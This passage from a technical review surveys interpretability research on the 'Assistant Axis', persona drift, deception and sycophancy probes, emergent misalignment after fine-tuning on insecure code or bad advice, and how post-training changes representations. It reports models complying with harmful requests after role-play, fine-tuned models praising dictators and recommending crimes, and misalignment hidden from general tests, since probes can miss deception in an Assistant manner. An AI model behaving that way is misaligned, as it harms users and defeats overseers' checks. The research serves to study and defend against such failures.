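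axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the role vectors

The axis seems to come partly from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed the phrase "My job is to" with helpful human jobs, such as therapist or consultant.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Much of the drift may therefore be a response to what the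 user has just said, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

Lu and colleagues had models answer a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then made a harmful request. Models tended to comply more often when their first answer was further from the Assistant end of the axis, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But this distance does not show what kind of character has replaced the Assistant. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant end, and only the demon often gave harmful answers.

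Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum value τ for the activation's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 2 and h·v is 0.5 (invented numbers), the formula adds 1.5v, which raises h·v to 2. If h·v is already above 2, nothing changes. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues compared many settings on these tests before choosing one, so the figure may be slightly too high.

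### Probes for deception and sycophancy in persona coordinates

Probes for deception and sycophancy often fail on data unlike their training examples. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested whether persona directions could help. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as fact checker, and found the three main directions along which the role vectors varied. They then described every activation x by its position along those three directions,

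(u₁·x, u₂·x, u₃·x)

and trained probes on these three numbers instead of the thousands in the full activation. They did the same for sycophancy, using roles such as flatterer and critic.

They had five datasets for each behaviour, and trained probes on one dataset at a time before testing them on the others. For most pairs of datasets, probes using the persona coordinates did better than probes using full activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probes transferred worst. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the persona-coordinate probes sometimes did worse. One would expect both results if the three directions leave out misleading details of a dataset along with some useful ones.

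Persona coordinates therefore seem to help, at least on the two small models tested (3 and 8 billion parameters). The training sets had only 84 to 599 examples, and the advantage may shrink with more data. A probe of this kind also detects resemblance to the deceptive characters used to build it, so the three numbers might hardly change if a model misled a user while keeping the manner of its ordinary Assistant.

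### A different character or a changed model

Like the truth readings in long conversations, a model's position on the Assistant Axis can shift while its weights stay the same. Even if two versions of a model differ on the same prompts, training may only have changed which character the model plays by default. One way to check is to prompt both versions to play a different character. If only the default character changed, the difference should disappear, whereas a change in the model's general knowledge should affect every character.

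*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* applied this test to false beliefs that its training documents attributed to Qwen3. It compared two hypotheses. In the first, the network predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say, including that character's mistakes. In the second, the network is Qwen3, so the character cannot lack knowledge that the network contains. One of the false beliefs was that lipoic acid plays no part in how a certain enzyme works. For each belief, the researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents, then asked it 16 questions under five system prompts. Half the questions were about what Qwen3 believes, and half were about the fact itself.

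Under every prompt, the model reported that Qwen3 held the false belief. When asked about the fact itself, it gave the false answer more often when the system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or was absent. The model had therefore kept the correct fact, and its false answers depended largely on being called Qwen3.

The effect was weaker when the belief could hurt someone. For example, the model was less likely to state that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only at industrial temperatures. A pure predictor should reproduce harmful mistakes as readily as harmless ones, so this result counts against the first hypothesis. The test also worked less well for some facts. The model repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when the prompt called it Claude. The authors had expected a stronger effect and concluded that the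 model is mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

It is also unclear whether the name changed the character or acted as an instruction. The false answers were most common under a prompt that explicitly told the model to role-play as Qwen3, and "You are Qwen3" could be a weaker version of the same request. The authors suggest training the identity into the weights and removing the system prompt. Truth probe readings under each name would also help, because the experiment measured only answers.

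### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment raises the same question. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Such a model will praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects, according to Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1.

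Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining that the code was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so it seems to be caused by what the insecure answers imply about whoever gives them. However, Nadaf did not find this drop in Qwen2.5-14B, whose answers were misaligned 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

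### A harmful persona switched on

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, so the model also shows that character's other behaviour. This explanation of emergent misalignment is similar to the persona selection model's.

To find how the model represents the character internally, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from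 misaligned models suppressed them. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared in the answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most produced almost no misalignment. The size of a feature's change did not predict how well it steered the model, so an auditor can't assume that the largest change is the cause.

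Training also made features linked to refusals and the Assistant's identity less active, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that such features counteract the misalignment. Training therefore seems to weaken the Assistant persona as well as strengthen a villainous one.

Nadaf found the relevant directions before any harmful training. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers after a prompt describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and took the difference in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to up to 45.4%. This is good causal evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data,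 so the intervention may have worked by preventing that learning, not just by keeping the behaviour from spreading to other subjects.

### Earlier alignment eroded

Giordani (2025) proposes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on insecure code undoes earlier post-training and lets the base model's behaviour return. He compared the base, post-trained and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At each layer, he defined an alignment direction as the post-trained model's average activation minus the base model's. The misaligned model resembled the post-trained one in the early layers but moved towards the base model in the deeper ones.

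Those measurements did not include a model trained on secure code, so the movement could be a side effect of any similar fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt made this comparison on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained models on secure and insecure code by two methods: full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They measured the cosine between each model's overall change and two directions, one for earlier alignment and one for a misaligned persona. These are the results for the post-trained model:

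| Training | Movement along the alignment direction | Movement along the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| Secure code, LoRA | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | near zero |
| Insecure code, full fine-tuning | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.3% |
| Secure code, full fine-tuning | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.08 to −0.05 | near zero |

All four models moved back towards the base model by about the same amount, but only one became noticeably misaligned, so this erosion of post-training is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. It isn't necessary either, since LoRA training on insecure code made the base model, which had no post-training to lose, slightly misaligned (1.8%). Wang and colleagues likewise found that versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

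Some caution about the persona direction is warranted because Drake and Eberstadt derived it from misaligned LoRA models, including the ones in this comparison. It also does not explain every case. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 24% of the time, and steering away from the persona direction during training raised this to about 50%. Drake and Eberstadt take this to mean that medical advice causes misalignment through more than one direction. The result also resembles Anthropic's training experiment in reverse. If steering suppresses a trait that the model needs to fit the training data, training may have to change the weights more to produce that trait.

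### The ability to keep personas apart collapses

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training damages a model's ability to play several characters and keep them distinct. They asked models to answer 30 moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5 in the role of 100 different people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated each question ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, a measure of the answers' repeatability fell by 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, but harmful data made it worse. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

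To look for the same change in activations, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the differences between personas occupy. If λᵢ is the variance along each direction, the participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Two directions with variances of 4 and 4 give a ratio of 64/32 = 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 64/50 = 1.28. Moving every persona the same distance towards a villain would leave the ratio unchanged, so if it falls, something else must have changed. At the last layer of Qwen3-235B, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5% relative to the original model. This fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but the difference was only about half a point when averaged over all layers. There was only one training run for each kind of code.

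Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with ordinary models told to play a toxic character. The toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most misaligned models kept those ratings high. This counts against the simplest persona account, in which the model adopts one of the tested toxic characters and otherwise works as before. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a coherent change of character because general abilities survive. That does not rule out a collapse, because Costa and Vicente's models kept their general abilities too.

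### The model's picture of the world shifts

The best evidence that emergent misalignment changes what a model represents as true comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that truth readings for atrocity claims rose. The models were trained on medical advice, so they had not simply learned these claims from the training data.

*Knowingly Wrong* reports that training a model on statements it does not believe, according to truth probes, can induce misalignment, which suggests that beliefs and character might be connected. A model can fit such data in at least two ways. It can represent the statements as true, or keep representing them as false and speak as someone who asserts falsehoods. Under the second explanation, the model's original knowledge helps cause the misalignment, because asserting the statements amounts to lying only if the model represents them as false.

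### Where the evidence separates the accounts

The four accounts can be combined, but each alone would predict different measurements. Most of these predictions are inferences from the accounts rather than tests their authors proposed.

| Account | Truth probes | Persona directions | Retraining on good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful persona is switched on | Claims the character would make may rise, but should fall under another persona | Movement towards a harmful character, absent after harmless training | Fast, even with data on another subject |
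| Earlier alignment is eroded | Readings return towards the base model's | Movement towards the base model, without a specific villain | Has to restore what earlier post-training taught |
| Personas are no longer kept apart | Readings differ less between personas | Persona vectors occupy fewer directions | The Assistant may recover before role-play does |
| The picture of the world shifts | Selected falsehoods rise under every persona | No particular movement required | False claims may persist after the answers improve |

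Persona directions provide the best evidence so far. Drake and Eberstadt's comparison favours a harmful persona over erosion, at least for insecure code in one model family. The fall in the participation ratio also suggests some collapse, though the effect is small. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) complicates the persona account. According to Costa and Vicente, it found that a prompt's distance from the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicts whether the trained model responds harmfully. Prompting a model to be evil produced a different pattern, which would be surprising if training had switched on an evil persona on every topic.

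Truth probes cannot yet separate the accounts, because the rise in atrocity claims fits both a changed picture of the world and a character who believes those claims. Ordinary role-play barely moves truth readings, so the persona account needs a reason why this character moves them more. Erosion is a less natural explanation, because Du and colleagues found that truth directions carry over well from base models to their post-trained versions. The Qwen3 test would help here. If the atrocity readings returned to normal when a prompt gave the misaligned model another name, that would favour a change of character.

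Recovery seems to support the persona account only in part. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% by retraining it on 120 examples of secure code. Retraining it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the score to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so some effect of the original training remained.

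Other results cast doubt on fast recovery. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to restore alignment almost at once, but traced most of the effect to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. Its measurements of internal change rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. *Knowingly Wrong* describes an experiment in which harmless retraining hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the harmful training data.

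Wang and colleagues judged recovery mainly by the model's answers, which may improve before its representations do. Taking truth probe readings before and after retraining, on both general prompts and prompts resembling the harmful data, would help show what had recovered. If the answers improved but the atrocity claims still scored as high as they did before retraining, then retraining would not have restored the model's earlier representation of what is true.

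## Post-training: changed representations or a changed path to the answer

Ordinary post-training changes behaviour a great deal, as does training on unusual data such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can show whether such a change requires new representations or only a new readout of existing ones.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

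In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known answer, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pre-training, and that post-training only teaches it which of its existing formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

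The result was striking in 2023, but it concerned the quality of the answers, not what had changed inside the model. The training set contained just 13 examples of harmful or toxic requests, and the model responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. Examples that teach a model an assistant's style may not teach it to refuse reliably.

The hypothesis was also vague about what counts as knowledge or format. Critics such as Raghavendra and Lambert objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the idea in terms of program length. Let θ be a pre-trained model's weights, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

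C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The restated hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program. For example, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

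A short program can still change behaviour a lot, as the two-sentence Voldemort prompt did. The restated hypothesis is therefore about how much information an adaptation needs, and does not specify what the adaptation changes inside the model.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, criticises a stronger reading, in which fine-tuning adds a removable filter to a neutral core. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin argues that we can't assume it is reversible. Lin's argument is compatible with the original hypothesis, because a model could learn nearly all its facts in pre-training and still have no separate "alignment layer" to remove.

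### Truth directions transfer, but refusal directions do not

Du and colleagues looked for changes inside the models by patching between true and false statements to map where factual knowledge influences the answer. On seven datasets, the maps for the base and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B had correlations of 0.98 or higher. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity because the researchers first set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so agreement about unimportant positions counts too. Individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

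They also patched activations from one version into the other. The base model's activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model could not fully use.

The truth direction carried over well. On Llama, steering the post-trained model with the base model's truth direction worked about as well as steering it with its own. The refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, did not carry over. The base model's direction had a very low cosine with the post-trained model's. Du and colleagues then tested several refusal directions on the fully post-trained Llama, removing them on harmful requests and adding them on harmless ones:

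| Refusal direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The same model | 1% | 100% |
| A version with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its refusal direction may mark harmful content without leading to a refusal. An auditor who checked only the truth direction would have concluded that little had changed. One direction's stability is weak evidence that another is stable, even in the same pair of models. Refusal is also closer to a value than truth is, because it concerns what the model will do.

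### Sensitivity and bias

A probe can work equally well on two models whose answers differ. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this by asking models whether a person or an AI had written a text. The evidence is in the text, so the model doesn't need to recall facts. The German texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

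To score the answers, he used a measure from psychology called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a general preference for one answer. If "AI" is the answer to detect, the hit rate is the share of AI texts that the judge calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the judge calls AI. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A judge who calls 84% of AI texts and 50% of human texts AI has a d′ of 1 − 0 = 1. A more reluctant judge, with rates of 50% and 16%, has a d′ of 0 − (−1) = 1. The two are equally sensitive but set different thresholds for answering "AI". A negative d′ means that the judge finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts, which a mere preference for one answer cannot cause.

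Many of the models gave the same answer to almost every text, so Laubrock ranked the texts by how much more probable "AI" was than "human" as the model's answer. Laubrock then calculated the AUC of that ranking and converted it to d′ using d′ = √2 · z(AUC). An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.

### The answers do not use what the probes can read

Probes two thirds of the way through the network separated the two classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Many of the models' own answers scored near zero, and some scored clearly below zero, such as −1.01 for Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments after post-training.

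A classifier based only on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes on the chat messages, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary and style. They do not show that the models had recognised the AI texts as such. The experiment therefore tests whether the models use ordinary cues preserved in their activations when they answer, not whether they are hiding a conclusion they have already reached.

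On the same plain prompt, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall in d′ from 0 to −0.34 would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The average change stayed fairly similar when Laubrock changed the wording (−0.29 over three prompts), but d′ fell with every prompt in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

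Several developers released model versions from each stage of post-training, so Laubrock could see when the change happened. Most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers. On the textbook summaries, d′ fell from +0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5 and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2, then changed little in the later stages.

Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. When the prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by

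ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Some of this difference arises because post-trained models generally gave more extreme log-odds. Laubrock tentatively suggests that post-trained models also treat the stated share less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer.

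### Stitching two versions together

Laubrock used model stitching to find which weights caused the change. A stitched model runs the first few layers of one version, then passes the activations to the remaining layers of another. This works without any adjustment because both versions started from the same pre-trained weights. If post-training had altered only the last steps towards an answer, the remaining layers should determine the result.

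A combination of the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored +0.59 on the textbook summaries, at least as well as the base model. The reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole deficit relative to the base model.

The Apertus results also show a weakness of the method, since −0.50 is far below the score of either original version. Stitching shows that the early weights can transfer the difference to another network, but not that the early layers compute it. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's early layers did not produce it.

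Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, found the largest effect in late layers instead. Zhou decoded a next-token distribution p_ℓ at each layer and measured its distance from the model's final distribution p_L:

gap at layer ℓ = KL(p_ℓ ‖ p_L)

The gap is the difference between a layer's prediction and the model's final one. In six pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version settled on its prediction in later layers than the base version. Zhou then swapped feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, between the two versions. Putting late blocks from the tuned models into the base models widened the gap near the output by 0.34 nats, while early and middle blocks narrowed it slightly. Putting late blocks from the base models into the tuned models narrowed it by 0.51 nats.

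The two studies measured different things, so these results can both be right. In a test on Gemma, replacing the tuned model's late blocks with the base model's lowered the rating of its assistant-like manner from 4.73 to 3.93, with no similar drop on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Late layers may therefore matter more for manner, and early ones for how the model approaches a judgement like authorship. This is a guess that combines results from different models and tasks, and Zhou points out that late effects can depend on earlier computation.

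### Swapping activations at chosen tokens

Stitching exchanges the activations at every token. Laubrock also exchanged activations between versions at selected tokens, to find where in the prompt the difference lay. If the change was in how the model represents the text, swapping activations at the text's tokens should transfer the change. If it was in the readout, swapping them at the tokens after the text should have more effect, because those tokens carry the question and the cue for the answer.

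At layer 16, the second prediction held in both Apertus and OLMo 2. Giving the fine-tuned Apertus model the base model's activations on the textbook summary left it near chance. Giving it the base model's activations on the tokens after the summary raised its d′ from −0.04 to +0.41, almost the base model's score. The opposite swap lowered the base model's d′ from +0.43 to −0.42.

In the lower layers, up to layer 12, the activations on the text carried some of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. By layer 16, the later tokens have already drawn information from the text, so a swap at that layer also transfers any earlier change in how the model processed the text. The swap therefore shows where the difference is at layer 16, but not where it began.

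The probe results were similar. On the text tokens, a probe trained on one version of the model worked almost as well on the other, though many scores were too close to the maximum to reveal a small loss. At the last token, the loss grew in deeper layers, reaching 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ on average. Even retrained probes did worse at that token after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts. Some information therefore became harder to read at the last token, where the model forms its answer, but remained available on the text tokens.

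Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested trained dispositions in a similar way. The KV cache holds results from earlier tokens that a model uses as it writes. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had each original model write answers using the cache of a fine-tuned version. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer.

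Sycophancy, refusing harmless requests and answering in German also transferred through the cache. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer, so they depended on the fine-tuned weights being active while the model wrote its answer. Most of the transferable effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat format, especially the last token before the answer. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may act like learned steering towards behaviour the original model can already produce. Their main experiments used LoRA, and models trained with full fine-tuning or a higher learning rate seemed to rely less on the cache.

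These findings blur the distinction between a changed representation and a changed readout. A changed activation on a system-prompt token is a changed representation, but it can redirect the answer while the facts in the user's text stay readable, so a truth probe on those facts would not detect the change.

### Negated statements

Laubrock's authorship texts are private, so he repeated the analysis on public true and false statements, where post-training had the opposite effect. The statements were negated claims about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes classified them perfectly in every base model, with the maximum possible d′ of 4.54, but some of the models' answers were poor:

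| Model | Base model's answers | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | (no version released) | 4.54 |

Supervised fine-tuning therefore corrected the answers where the base model had processed the negation incorrectly. It didn't help where the base model already answered correctly, and it made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

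Fine-tuning changed the models internally in a way the perfect probe scores don't show. When Laubrock trained a probe only on ordinary statements and applied it to negated ones, it ranked false statements above true ones in the Apertus base model (−1.43), but true above false after fine-tuning (+3.05). The base model's ordinary truth direction seems to have tracked whether the city and country belonged together, ignoring the "not". A truth direction can therefore look stable on simple statements and still give different results on slightly harder ones after fine-tuning.

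Stitching placed the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16, deeper than the authorship change but still no later than the middle of the network. Laubrock then measured how much of it each swap of activations transferred:

share = (d′ after swap − d′ of recipient) / (d′ of donor − d′ of recipient)

In OLMo 2, the base model scored 0.34 on the subset used for this test, and the fine-tuned model scored 3.09. When the base model was given the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations on the statement alone, it scored 2.59, which recovered 2.25 of the 2.75 difference, or about 82%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the representation of the statement and not only the readout, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. The effect persisted when the statement came before the question, so it did not depend on the task appearing first. In Apertus, activations on the statement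 transferred at most 23% of the difference, and most of the improvement appeared on the tokens after the statement.

### Two thousand labels can set the direction

The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training harmed one judgement and repaired another. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. A sample of Apertus's data showed the same pattern. This suggests that post-training improves a readout when the data include valid examples of the judgement, but a search by keyword patterns can miss examples and cannot establish a cause.

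He therefore ran an experiment. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra judgements of news texts. In the different versions, the extra labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. Another version practised classifying the texts by topic. These are the d′ scores of the resulting answers:

| Extra judgements | New texts like those in training | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
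|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic instead of author | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook texts but made them worse than chance on chat messages. Probes for authorship worked about as well as before on all three test sets, and probes on the text tokens transferred between the model versions with almost no loss. The training had mainly changed which cues the model used to answer.

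The reversal on chat messages supports this explanation. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model, before fine-tuning, to separate AI news from human news, then applied it to the chat messages. The probe tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, because some features that mark AI news are more common in human chat. After fine-tuning with correct labels, the model's answers to individual messages had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after fine-tuning with random labels. Their correlation with the scores of a word-frequency classifier was 0.32. Fine-tuning seems to have connected the answer to a signal the base model already represented, even where that signal was misleading.

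The experiment shows that a small training signal can set the direction of a readout. It does not explain the original decline, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline. The official supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 updated every weight using about 940,000 conversations, while Laubrock trained LoRA adapters on about 2% of those conversations.

### What "superficial" leaves open

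Post-training can change a model's behaviour considerably while leaving most of the information a probe can decode in place. On negated statements, Apertus went from below-chance to perfect accuracy, yet probes could decode perfectly whether the statements were true both before and after. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about where a model's knowledge comes from, at least for these judgements and for models of up to 12 billion parameters. The early and middle layers carried the changes Laubrock traced, so post-training is not superficial in the sense of affecting only the last layers.

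A change in readout can also be hard to undo. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most models' authorship judgements, but in all five comparisons the post-trained model remained less sensitive than its base model. Replacing Apertus's early layers with those of its base model restored the judgement, but nobody checked whether the combined model still worked as an assistant.

Lin describes a case in which reversal partly succeeded. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, avoids some political subjects partly because of its training and partly because of filters in the official app. Removing the filters leaves the trained behaviour in place. Independent groups reduced this behaviour by fine-tuning the model on uncensored answers or by editing selected weights, and largely preserved the model's other abilities. The trained behaviour was therefore not permanent, but reducing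 it took further changes to the weights.

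## Measuring how far a trained model has moved from its reference

An auditor who has both a trained model and its reference model can run the same texts through each and compare the activations, which can reveal changes that examining the trained model alone would not. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features whose activity had changed most. Eight of them had become weaker. None of those eight was among the trained model's 20 most active features, so ranking that model's features by activity alone would have missed them.

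Several measures reduce such a comparison to a number or a short list of words. Suppose the auditor records one activation per text at the same layer of both models, giving two lists, x₁ … xₙ from the reference model and y₁ … yₙ from the trained one. The measures vary in which differences between the lists affect the result.

### The angle between two probe directions

To compare how the models represent one property, such as truth, the auditor needs labelled texts. A probe trained on each model gives two directions, θ and θ′, and the measure is the cosine between them:

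cos(θ, θ′) = θ·θ′ / (‖θ‖ ‖θ′‖)

The cosine covers only the labelled property and doesn't show whether a particular statement has moved along the direction. The comparison makes sense because the trained model started from the reference model's weights, so each coordinate plays roughly the same part in both. If two models were trained from different random weights, they could represent truth equally well and the cosine between their truth directions could still be near 0.

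A cosine below 1 does not by itself prove that training changed anything. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes to so few statements that probes fitted to different samples from the same model would not align perfectly. They also rescaled every coordinate to a standard spread before fitting, so a change in spread alone can alter the fitted weights. An auditor can estimate the effect of sampling by comparing two probes trained on the reference model with different statements. Sturgeon and colleagues put the typical cosine between random directions at about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.4 indicates considerable similarity.

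### Linear CKA

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no labels. It tests whether texts that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. The auditor subtracts each model's average activation from its list, then takes the dot product of every pair of texts, Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ in the reference model and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ in the trained one. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

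where each sum runs over all pairs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two sets of dot products are proportional.

Take four statements with activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which already average to zero. If training rotates everything by 90 degrees, they become (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Every dot product stays the same, so

CKA = 68 / √(68 · 68) = 1

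If the first statement is true and the second false, the truth direction has rotated from horizontal to vertical. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0, which indicates a complete change, even though CKA detects none. If the later layers had adapted to the rotation, the model's answers would be the same as before.

CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which the texts vary most. Suppose training leaves the first two statements alone and moves the other two to (0, 0), so that the model no longer tells them apart. Then

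CKA = 64 / √(68 · 64) ≈ 0.97

The score has hardly changed, even though one of the two distinctions has vanished. CKA also does not detect any constant that training adds to every activation, because it first subtracts the averages.

Ciaperoni and colleagues computed CKA at each layer of their half-billion-parameter medical model. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time, and the training lowered this by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% interval). CKA stayed high in the early layers and dropped in the last three, most of all in the third from last. The layer profile kept almost the same shape when the researchers paraphrased the prompts and when they repeated the training with three random seeds (correlation 0.99 in both cases). The same layers therefore diverged each time, but the correlation doesn't show whether they diverged by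 the same amount.

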